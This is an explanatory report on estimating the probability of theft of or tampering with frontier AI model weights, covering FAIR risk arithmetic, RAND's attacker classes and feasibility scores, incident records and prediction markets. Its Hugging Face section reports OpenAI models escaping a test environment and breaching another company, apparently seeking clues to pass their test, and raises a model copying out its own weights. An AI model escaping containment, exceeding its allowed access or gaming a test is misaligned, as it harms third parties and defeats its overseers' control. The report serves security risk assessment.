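# Estimating the Probability of Theft of or Tampering with Frontier AI Model Weights from Security Indicators

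## What weights are, and how security risk is calculated

A trained large artificial intelligence (AI) model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training starts with more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes its data. The final values determine what the model can do. To run the model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and performs a long series of calculations on them using the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model as well as the developer can, without the filters, account checks and monitoring on the developer's own service.

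An outsider or a disloyal employee may therefore want to copy the weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, or to alter them while the developer is still using them. Developers, and governments worried about who else might run such a model, want to know how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. The standard procedure in information security is to estimate how often attackers will succeed and the loss from each success, then multiply the two. Most of the difficulty lies in finding these numbers.

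### Why one file carries so much

A model's weights combine the results of nearly everything expensive about training: computing power, data, and improvements in method. RAND, an American research organisation, gave this as a main reason for focusing on weights in its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

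A thief pays none of this but does need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one, and a thousand tokens make about 750 words). At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are for models that are now several generations old, but models attract thieves because they cost so much less to run than to make.

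A thief also needs the architecture, the layout of calculations that the weights fit into. This is less of a barrier than it sounds, because many employees have to know the architecture, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weight file.

A developer's advantage includes its techniques for building models as well as the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the weight file, which gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability", with these techniques, which also help their holder build the next model. The weights reveal some of the techniques, so a thief who has only the file gets one finished model and perhaps some hints about how to make another.

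The size of model weights makes them easier to protect. GPT-4's weights probably fill terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block than a stolen document, and most staff can do their work without read access to the whole file. But a developer that sells access to its model has to keep the weights on machines that customers can reach, at least indirectly, over the internet. Copies are also kept in training clusters, research environments and internal tools, and sometimes on a customer's own servers.

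### Theft, tampering, leak and distillation

Theft here means unauthorised copying of the weights themselves. The developer keeps its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. Tampering means unauthorised alteration of the weights, or of what produces them, such as training data or training code, while the developer keeps using the model. Security specialists call theft a loss of confidentiality and tampering a loss of integrity. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, altered weights can make a model's output wrong, useless or even dangerous.

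In an accidental leak, the weights get out without a break-in, for instance because an administrator misconfigured a storage system or someone with a legitimate copy passed it on. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Nobody can recall stolen or leaked weights once copies are circulating, but a developer that discovers tampering can restore the model if it still has a clean copy.

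In distillation, an imitator sends the target model many questions and trains another model on the answers, without taking the target's weights. The new model behaves like the original to some degree but has its own weights. Extraction is closely related, but it tries to reconstruct the target's actual weights or structure from its answers.

These distinctions matter for any estimate because the four events have different causes and leave different evidence. If a company counts every suspected distillation campaign as attempted theft, it will record many attempts, and their success rate will be almost useless for judging how well its servers resist intruders. Published classifications do not always separate the four events. RAND includes both distillation and extraction among its 38 ways of stealing weights. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*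 (Huwyler, 2025) has a single entry for "Model Extraction/Theft" under threats to intellectual property, and puts hidden backdoors in a model under poisoning, which it describes as rare but high in impact. Anyone who uses a frequency from such a source has to check which events it counts.

### From attempts to an expected loss

The simplest version of the calculation is annualised loss expectancy, which is the expected number of loss events per year multiplied by the loss from one event. Textbooks usually calculate the loss from one event by multiplying the asset's value by the share of it that the event destroys. This suits a warehouse fire better than the theft of model weights, because a developer whose weights are copied still has a working model.

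Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) keeps the multiplication but breaks each of its two terms into smaller factors. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) describes FAIR as one of the most established quantitative frameworks for cyber risk. According to *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026), FAIR calculates frequency by multiplying how often attackers try by the probability that an attempt succeeds. FAIR calls this probability "vulnerability", a word that in security usually means a flaw in a piece of software. The plainer terms "attempt frequency" and "success probability" avoid the confusion.

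Success probability depends in turn on how capable the attacker is and how strongly the defences resist. FAIR calculates loss by adding the direct losses from the event to the secondary losses caused by other people's reactions, such as customers leaving or regulators imposing fines. *MAGIC* (2022), which presents a method for estimating how often cyber incidents occur, points out that FAIR's users can work at whichever layer of the tree they are able to estimate. A developer with good records of past intrusions could enter the frequency of successful attacks directly, while one without them would have to calculate it from the frequency of attempts and the probability that an attempt succeeds.

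Three formulas then connect the factors:

rate = attempt frequency × success probability

annual probability = 1 − exp(−rate)

expected annual loss = rate × mean loss

The rate is the expected number of successful attacks per year, so it can exceed 1 and is not a probability. The middle formula converts it into the chance of at least one successful attack in a year. This holds if successful attacks occur independently of one another at a steady average rate, in which case the number per year follows a Poisson distribution. Under that distribution, the chance of no successful attacks is exp(−rate), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the rate. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of one or more.

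The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer expects 4 serious attempts a year to steal its weights, each with a 5% chance of success. The expected rate is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 successful thefts per year. The probability of at least one successful theft in a year is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. If a theft costs $2 billion on average, the expected annual loss is 0.2 × $2 billion = $0.4 billion.

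In this example the rate (20%) and the annual probability (18%) are close, and people often treat them as the same. The difference grows as the rate rises. With 20 attempts instead of 4, the rate is 1 and the annual probability is 63%. The chance of at least one theft over five years at the original rate of 0.2 is also 63%, if nothing changes in that time.

The expected annual loss is also calculated by counting the full $2 billion for every theft, including a second theft of the same model in the same year, which is a rather poor assumption for weights. If only the first theft did damage, the figure would be about $0.36 billion. The difference is small here, but it grows with the rate of theft.

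Independence is the more doubtful assumption. An intelligence service that fails once will probably try again, knowing more than it did the first time, and an unpatched flaw that lets one group in may let in others. The formula treats such attempts as evenly spread, although they come in clusters.

Many organisations work with ratings instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the usual procedure in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012). The inputs resemble FAIR's. They are threat sources and events, vulnerabilities and the conditions that favour an attack, impact, and likelihood. The assessor gives each a rating from very low to very high, and the five ratings correspond to bands of 0–4, 5–20, 21–79, 80–95 and 96–100 on a scale of 0 to 100. The assessor separately rates how likely an adversary is to start an attack and how likely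 the attack, once started, is to do harm. The guide provides tables for combining these two ratings, and then for combining the result with the impact rating.

Ratings are quick to produce and do not imply more precision than the assessor has, but they can hide large differences in risk. A "low" success probability can mean anything from 5% to 20%. In the invented example, an increase from 5% to 20% raises the annual probability of theft from 18% to 55% and the expected annual loss from $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion. Huwyler cites research which found that risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine such ratings, give arbitrary and inconsistent results.

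### Ranges in place of single numbers

An assessor who estimates the success probability at 5% might believe that the true value lies anywhere between 0.5% and 10%. FAIR allows for this uncertainty by taking its inputs as probability distributions, which spread each estimate over a range of values. A Monte Carlo simulation then generates many thousands of simulated years. For each year, it draws a number of successful attacks from one distribution, draws a loss for each attack from another, and adds up the losses.

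Sorting the totals produces a loss exceedance curve. For every amount of money, the curve gives the share of simulated years in which the loss was larger. To continue the invented example, keep the rate at 0.2 and suppose that the assessor is 90% confident that a theft would cost between about $0.14 billion and $7 billion. A log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very large losses, fits this range with a median of $1 billion and the same mean as before, $2 billion. Some points on the curve are then roughly these:

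| Annual loss greater than | Probability (invented example) |
|---|---|
| $0 | 18% |
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $5 billion | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% |

The expected annual loss is still $0.4 billion, but the loss is zero in about four years out of five and exceeds $5 billion in about one year in fifty. For a developer deciding how much money to hold in reserve, or whether it could survive a theft, the lower rows of the table are more useful than the average.

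Using a distribution also changes the answer when the rate itself is uncertain. Suppose the success probability is either 0.5% or 9.5%, and the assessor thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 5%, and the annual probability of theft falls only from 18% to 17%. But the chance of at least one theft over five years falls from 63% to 47%, because there is a 50% chance that the defences are very good and stay that way. An assessor who enters only the average will therefore overstate the long-run risk.

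Researchers have built several tools of this kind for AI systems. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a free tool that starts with a diagram of the system. The user marks assets in the diagram, such as training data or a model, and the tool searches public catalogues of attacks on AI for threats to them. Experts then estimate a best and a worst case for the financial impact and for the number of occurrences, and state how confident they are. The tool uses these estimates to build a log-normal distribution of losses and a Poisson distribution of occurrences, runs 100,000 simulations, and draws the loss exceedance curve.

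It also displays an optimistic, an expected and a pessimistic loss as headline figures, at the probability levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These could be badly misleading for a rare and very costly event, so the curve is safer to use. If the figures are read as percentiles of the annual loss, all three would be zero in the invented example, because 82% of the simulated years contain no theft.

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) puts AI risks directly into a FAIR model. Its main change is to derive the strength of the defences from both security controls, such as limits on access, and the accuracy and robustness of the AI system itself. It treats fines from data protection authorities as a secondary loss, to be estimated from the authorities' past reasoning. "Value at risk" is a finance term for the loss that a year has only a small, stated probability of exceeding. Huwyler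 recommends using the 95% level, which one year in twenty exceeds, to set reserves. In the invented example, that would be a little over $2 billion.

These tools organise estimates that have to come from elsewhere. Von der Assen and colleagues rely on experts because AI security is so new. Huwyler tested his nine categories on 133 incidents from a public database, reported between May and November 2025. Of these, 81 involved misuse, 36 unreliable output and 7 the supply chain, which leaves 9 for the other six categories combined, including intellectual property theft. The database holds only reported incidents, and a company whose weights have been stolen has little reason to report the theft. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* similarly objects that the inputs to FAIR, and to later versions that relax some of its modelling restrictions, may be unavailable,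 or hard to estimate and validate from an organisation's own records.

The way FAIR measures loss is also limited. It measures losses in money, and *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* objects that other harms count only if someone can translate them into money. That may be tolerable for a stolen customer database, but if a stolen model could help its new owner attack a power grid, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and multiplying likelihood by loss can then give a misleading result.

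### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of defence

A hobbyist and an intelligence service do not have the same chance of success, so a single probability cannot describe both. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of operation that each can stop. It drew on interviews with security specialists from government, industry and the AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

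| Class | Resources of the operation, at most roughly | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely stops OC1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, capable groups making a low-priority effort | SL2: likely stops most of OC2 |
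| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops OC3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most of OC4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, with state resources | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of OC5 |

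The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency may mount an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. The wording of the levels weakens towards the bottom of the table, from "likely" to "could plausibly claim", and RAND gives no percentage for either phrase. In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

The classes are useful for the calculation because their rates can be added. An assessor can estimate attempt frequency and success probability for each class, multiply the two, and sum the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer faces 20 OC2 attempts a year with a success probability of 0.1% each, and 2 OC4 attempts with a success probability of 9% each. The OC2 attempts contribute 0.02 to the annual rate and the OC4 attempts 0.18, which gives the same total of 0.2 as before.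 The 2 OC4 attempts account for 90% of that rate, so a security team that ranked classes by number of attempts would prioritize the wrong one.

RAND gives no figures for how often attackers target AI companies. It notes that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that is their capacity against all targets worldwide. It also scored how feasible each attack method is for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5, but these scores are not probabilities that a whole theft would succeed.

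All of this concerns theft, which RAND defines broadly enough to include imitation. RAND explicitly excluded the integrity of the weights from its scope, so a developer that reaches SL3 can claim protection against criminals and insiders who want to copy its model, but cannot make an equivalent claim about those who want to alter it. Some defences help against both, since an intruder who cannot reach the weights can neither read nor change them. But RAND did not include attack methods that matter mainly for tampering, such as poisoning the training data. RAND's later design, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, aims to protect both the confidentiality and the integrity of the weights, but requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

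## Past incidents and published forecasts as a starting probability

An assessor who does not trust separate estimates of attempts and success can instead count how often thieves have taken weights, much as car insurers use past claims to set premiums. For frontier models, though, the public count of thefts is zero, and most published forecasts come from very small groups. An assessor can still derive a starting probability from this material, but must assume how common theft was likely to be before considering the record and what share of thefts would become public, and these two assumptions affect the result more than the record does.

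### Thefts, leaks and near misses

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have emerged between then and early October 2026. However, RAND's 2024 count includes one irreversible leak, that of Meta's language model LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023. It arguably includes a second, of a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Press coverage described the Mistral model as nearing GPT-4's performance, so it may not have been among the most capable models of its time.

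Both counts can be right because leaks are different from thefts. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and Mistral had supplied its model to early customers. In each case, someone with a legitimate copy seems to have passed it on, so nobody had to break into the developer's servers. The safety report's wording also allows for thefts that only the victim or a government knows about.

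An assessor should count the leaks when estimating how likely a developer is to lose control of a model by any route, but not when estimating how well its servers resist intruders. An assessor who counts them should also include every developer that hands out weights under restrictions.

Near misses, meaning break-ins or insider thefts at AI companies in which the culprit took something other than the weights, are more common. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, recalls a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Traders commenting on Manifold's prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…* add two more. In 2023 an intruder reached an internal OpenAI forum, a breach that became public only in 2024. In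 April 2026 outsiders gained unauthorised access to a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Anthropic said that they had not stolen the weights. These comments are a weak source for the details, but neither incident would count as theft of weights under any definition.

The four cases are not equally close to a theft of weights. The people who got into the Mythos preview could apparently use the model, but that is a long way from copying it. Emails and design documents are small and widely read, so losing them proves less about the protection of the weights. (Distillation campaigns do not count as near misses.)

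### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the most unusual recent incident, the attackers were AI models. Around the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, an online library where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the breach and blamed an autonomous AI system from outside the company. On 21 July OpenAI said that the system was one of its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in what it believed was a closed environment. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue and hacked another tech company* (2026), the models escaped that environment and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold clues about how to pass the test.

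ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines to contain it and confirmed that its supply chain remained intact, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). That check matters because other developers build on the models they download there. Neither account reports a theft of frontier weights. The models might also have carried some of OpenAI's own weights out with them. On 9 September 2026, 14 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* (2026) gave a 7% chance that this would be confirmed by the end of the year.

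Even so, the incident adds AI systems to the list of possible attackers, and they fit badly into RAND's five classes, which measure an operation by its people, time and money. *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, in Business Standard, cites unnamed sources who said a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for such an attack, while the models took hours. By labour alone, two weeks of work by one skilled person is an OC2 operation, the second-lowest class, but OpenAI called the attack unprecedented and state of the art. If software can do weeks of work in hours, an attacker can make many more attempts on the same budget, and the budget becomes a poor guide to what the attacker can do.

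The models also started inside a developer's systems, where the weights are. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer without permission, that would be theft as used here, even with no human thief.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already led its author to expect that frontier models were capable of such a hack. An assessor who had followed those tests would therefore have little reason to raise their estimate of the models' abilities after the incident. The surprise was that the models used those abilities on a real company without being asked.

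### What zero thefts allow

A record with no thefts rules out very high theft rates, but it does not imply a rate of zero. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the rate.

Suppose that five developers have each held weights worth stealing for three years, which makes 15 developer-years without a known theft. (This count is invented, and a real one would depend on which companies and years the assessor thinks comparable.) Under the Poisson assumption introduced earlier, the chance of seeing no theft in that time is exp(−15 × rate). The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

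exp(−15 × rate) = 0.05

rate = ln(20) / 15 ≈ 3.0 / 15 = 0.20 per year

The shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/n after n years without an event. The clean record is only just compatible with a rate of 0.20, at which each developer would lose its weights once every five years on average, an annual probability of 18%. For all five developers together, the bound is one theft a year, or a 63% chance of at least one in a given year.

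All of this assumes every theft becomes public. If only a quarter do, 15 years of partial observation are equivalent to 3.75 years of full observation. The bound rises to 3.0 / 3.75 = 0.80 thefts a year, or an annual probability of 55%.

An upper bound is the worst case that the record allows, and an assessor usually wants a best estimate as well. That requires a prior, meaning a probability distribution for the rate that describes what the assessor believed before looking at the record. (Bayes' rule then combines the two, and the same rule can later update the result on security indicators.) The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for people who claim to know very little. For a Poisson rate it is proportional to one over the square root of the rate, and after x thefts in T years it gives an average rate of

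(x + 0.5) / T

With no thefts in 15 years, the estimated rate is 0.5 / 15, or about 0.03 a year. The 0.5 comes entirely from the prior. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, would replace it with 1, which doubles the estimate. No experiment would show which of the two priors is right.

An assessor who has read a lot about espionage might be as confident in a rate of one theft every two years as if she had watched five thefts in ten developer-years. Adding the 15 clean years lowers her estimate to 5 / 25, or 0.20 a year. The table compares these cases. Its probabilities for the three priors are slightly lower than the simple formula would give because they average over the remaining uncertainty about the rate.

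| Assumption about the rate | Annual probability if all thefts become public | If a quarter become public |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 3% (average rate 0.03) | 11% (0.13) |
| Flat prior | 6% (0.07) | 21% (0.27) |
| Prior worth five thefts in ten developer-years | 18% (0.20) | 30% (0.36) |
| No prior, 95% upper bound | 18% (0.20) | 55% (0.80) |

Every figure in the table is based on the same 15 clean years, yet the figures range from 3% to 55%. The definition of theft can change the result about as much. Counting the LLaMA leak as a theft triples the Jeffreys average to 0.10 a year, and counting the Mistral leak as well raises it to 0.17.

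The years may also not be comparable, because models have become more valuable since 2023 and defences have changed. Hardly any of the 15 years included AI systems able to do what OpenAI's models did in July 2026, so the record provides almost no evidence about that kind of attacker. Dropping the older years would make the sample more relevant, but the smaller sample would raise the bound.

Near misses offer a second way to estimate the rate. Suppose the 15 developer-years contained four near misses, and that one in ten such intrusions would have reached the weights with better luck or more effort. The rate is then 4/15 × 0.1, or about 0.03 a year. The match with the Jeffreys figure is a coincidence, since the numbers are invented. This method has the advantage of starting from actual events, but the "one in ten" is a guess about the attackers' chance of success.

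### Thefts that never become public

A theft enters the record only if somebody notices it and somebody announces it. If half of thefts are noticed and half of those are announced, a quarter become public, which is the share in the right-hand column. Nobody seems to have measured either rate for model weights.

States are the attackers most likely to go unnoticed. RAND writes that most advanced persistent threats, in which skilled intruders stay inside a network, last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how often advanced attacks happen. Outsiders cannot check this testimony, and people who work on secret attacks may overrate them, but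 intelligence services are probably good at hiding their operations.

Victims may also fail to notice a theft. Participants in the discussions behind the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) thought that many AI labs still had security closer to a university's or a start-up's, which left them open to compromises they would not detect. Bengio and colleagues add that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. A government could therefore learn of a theft before the victim did, and might have reasons not to disclose it.

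Other fields at least show that states can steal from well-guarded targets. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites China's theft of many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion, and shows the aircraft beside a Chinese lookalike. A stolen model would be harder to spot, because a thief can run it in a closed data centre for as long as it is useful, while a fighter has to fly where people can photograph it.

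There are also reasons to expect that a theft would be discovered. The size of the weights makes copying harder to hide, and a thief who sells access to the model or posts it online reveals the theft. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, Dean (2025) imagines China stealing the leading American model and expects the US government to find out within a month. Dean is much more optimistic about detection than RAND, although the government might not tell anyone about the theft.

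A single reporting share for all attackers is too crude. Perhaps half of criminal thefts would become public, because criminals tend to demand a ransom or sell what they have. If only one in twenty state thefts would, the upper bound for states is 0.20 × 20 = 4 thefts per developer per year, or a 98% annual probability of at least one theft. At such a low reporting share, the clean record hardly limits the estimate for states, so the assessor has to rely on other evidence rather than treat 98% as credible.

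More years without a publicly reported theft would not solve this, because the record only limits the theft rate multiplied by the share of thefts that become public. If there were 0.05 thefts a year and all became public, the record would look the same as if there were 0.5 a year and one in ten became public.

Delayed disclosure has a similar effect, even if every theft eventually becomes public. OpenAI's forum breach took about a year to become public. If thefts of weights took two years, only the first of the three years in the invented example would be informative today. That would leave 5 developer-years, which give an upper bound of 0.60 a year, or an annual probability of 45%.

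Getting thefts reported is easier than getting them discovered, even though victims have little reason to report them. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that several industries have incident reporting rules so that knowledge of what went wrong does not stay inside one organisation. A duty to report stolen weights, even confidentially to a regulator, would raise the share of discovered thefts that are recorded, but it would not help with thefts that nobody discovers.

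Disclosure of the Hugging Face incident was fairly encouraging, since the company went public within about a week. Hugging Face took longer to learn who was responsible. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind…*, relays a report that OpenAI took ten days to tell the company. But this intruder was very noisy, with more than 17,000 recorded actions, and a patient intelligence service would try to make far fewer.

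### Forecasts and prediction markets

Forecasters can use evidence that a count of past thefts leaves out, such as how quickly models are gaining value. Two websites, Metaculus and Manifold, host most of the public questions on weight theft. Metaculus combines the probabilities its users submit. On Manifold, users bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability.

The earliest question, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), asked in May 2022 whether a leak or hack would release Meta's OPT-175B model by the start of 2023. The 57 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. Two months after the deadline, Meta's LLaMA leaked. The forecast was good for OPT-175B, but it would have been badly misleading as an estimate of the chance that Meta would lose control of any model.

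The broadest question is Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab…*, which covers both theft and leaks before 2030. It had six forecasters in December 2024, too few to use its forecast as a starting probability. Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated…* is better designed in one respect, because its thresholds for the computation used to train the stolen model rise over time, so the theft of a small or outdated model would not count.

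The most active market found on weight theft itself is on Manifold. It resolves to yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 a cyberattack in which it believes the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. On 9 May 2026 the market had 36 traders and gave a probability of 41%. That probability is easy to move, as one bet of 78 units of play money lowered it from 43.3% to 39.6%. Two traders who explained their bets, both apparently automated accounts, estimated the probability at 18% and about 25%.

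Past incidents provide a rough check on that price. Four companies over the remaining eight months make about 2.6 developer-years. With the invented count of 15 developer-years without a publicly known theft, the Jeffreys prior gives an 8% chance of at least one such theft in that time, and the 95% upper bound gives about 40%. These figures need no correction for hidden thefts, because the market also counts only thefts that become public. The market's 41% is about equal to the upper figure. Traders may have had good reasons for a price that high, such as better attackers and more valuable models, but thin trading seems at least as likely an explanation.

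A second Manifold market, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a frontier…*, is even more thinly traded. It stood at 50% in December 2025 with three traders, which is close to having no forecast. Its rules are more useful than its forecast. To resolve yes, it requires a government, the victim, a security company or a major news outlet to publicly attribute the theft to a Russian actor, and both the theft and the attribution must happen before 2030.

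Dean describes one imagined future in which China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027, but gives no probability for the theft. Dean also reports that anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops found what Dean calls a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean does not say how many people answered, and people who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most of their profession.

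The workshop question is about whether a theft will happen, while the market questions are about whether a theft will become known. Only the second kind can be scored, which limits what one can learn from the workshop question. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. Suppose Anna gives a theft a 60% probability and Ben gives it 10%. If a state then steals the weights and nobody notices, the question resolves as "no", and Anna scores 0.36 and Ben 0.01. Had the theft been known, Anna would have scored 0.16 and Ben 0.81.

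Anna will learn from this to forecast the announcement instead of the theft. If she believes a theft is 60% likely but has only a one in four chance of becoming public, she should answer 15%. Market prices on theft are therefore better read as the probability that a theft happens and becomes public. Dividing by a guessed reporting share to account for hidden thefts can give odd results. If Manifold's 41% is right and a quarter of thefts become public, there is an 88% chance of at least one theft from those four companies between May and December 2026.

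One partial remedy is to allow more time for thefts to become public, for example by asking whether evidence will appear by 2040 that someone stole frontier weights before 2030. Forecasters would wait a long time for their scores, and a theft that never became public would still count as a "no".

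## The chance that an attempt at theft succeeds

The record of past thefts leaves the theft rate so uncertain that most assessors will also want to estimate it from how often attackers try and how likely each attempt is to succeed. Foreign intelligence services mostly keep secret how often they try. A developer knows its own defences and can pay people to test them, so the chance of success seems easier to estimate. Experts have scored individual methods of attack, and researchers have put percentages on the steps of an ordinary criminal break-in. Neither set of numbers gives the chance that a particular attacker steals a particular developer's weights, and most errors in estimating that chance come from treating them as if they did.

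### RAND's feasibility scores

In 2024 RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories, from running unauthorised code and misusing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It scored each method from 1 to 5 for each of its five classes of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

The scores are based on interviews with 32 experts and a series of workshops. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others worked in government or commercial security. RAND asked the experts for estimates, showed them its tentative scores, and invited them to object to any they thought were wrong. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or verbal opinions, so the published scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion rather than a calculated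 average.

RAND also disregarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not do something its members had already done. That is sensible, but it probably raises the scores, because one documented success can refute a low score, but no number of years without one can refute a high score.

The table gives some of the scores, from amateurs (OC1) to the top state operations (OC5).

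| Method of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using known flaws in software that the target has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a flaw nobody else knows about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network that has no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
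| Reconstructing weights from the model's answers (extraction) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Over the full list, OC1 and OC2 have no scores of 5, OC3 has two, OC4 has nine and OC5 has twenty. A top-priority state operation (OC5) could therefore expect more than half of the methods to work at least 80% of the time.

These numbers describe a much easier task than stealing a frontier model. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with widely available security products, at about SL1. A frontier developer should be well above that. For a method aimed at one specific defence, the experts assumed that the target had that defence. They also counted an attack as successful if it only brought the thief closer to the weights. The 5 for tricking staff in the OC3 column therefore means that a good criminal group will probably get something useful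 out of somebody at an average company. That is plausible, but it is very little evidence about the group's chance of stealing terabytes of weights.

The scores also mix ability with willingness, because RAND asked whether the attacker would go through with the attack given the cost and the risk. An armed break-in scores only 2 for leading state groups, presumably because they are reluctant, not because they lack weapons. In FAIR, reluctance lowers attempt frequency, so an assessor who multiplied this score by a low estimate of how often states try armed break-ins would count the reluctance twice.

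RAND is also slightly unclear about which actor in a class a score describes. In its explanatory box, the score represents the most capable actor, but the note under its table refers to an arbitrary one. This matters most for OC3, which groups criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees. A senior researcher may already have access to the weights but not know how to find a flaw in a server.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers, spies and eavesdropping, and especially about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals that equipment gives off. On the methods specific to AI, they agreed mainly that nobody could be confident. Unfortunately, they also disagreed much more about the two state classes than about OC1 to OC3, and states are the greatest threat to a developer with decent defences.

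RAND suspects the scores are too low, because attackers surely have methods the experts did not know about and the most advanced operations rarely become public. It also marked tricking staff, cracking passwords and all five AI-specific methods as ones whose nature could change very rapidly. The scores are more than two years old and predate the AI systems that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

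### From single steps to a whole theft

A thief has to get into the developer's network, gain enough access, find the weights and get a copy out. When every step has to succeed, the probabilities multiply. If an attempt takes five steps with an 80% chance each, its chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Alternative routes raise the chance of success, because the thief needs only one of them to work. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail. For three independent routes with chances of 20%, 10% and 5%, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 32%. A developer that closed the easiest route would still face a 14.5% chance of theft, and probably more, because the attacker would put the effort saved into the remaining routes. This arithmetic is behind RAND's conclusion that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation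 from the others.

The feasibility scores do not fit these formulas. The formula for a chain multiplies the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The experts judged each method with its prerequisites included, so a low score for a late step may already reflect the difficulty of the earlier ones, and multiplying the scores would then count that difficulty twice.

More suitable percentages exist for ordinary cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI helps attackers in nine scenarios, after first estimating a baseline for each with little or no AI. Their worked example is a ransomware group of about ten people with around $1 million, which puts it in OC3. The group breaks into firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing systems, then copies their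 data, encrypts the originals and demands payment.

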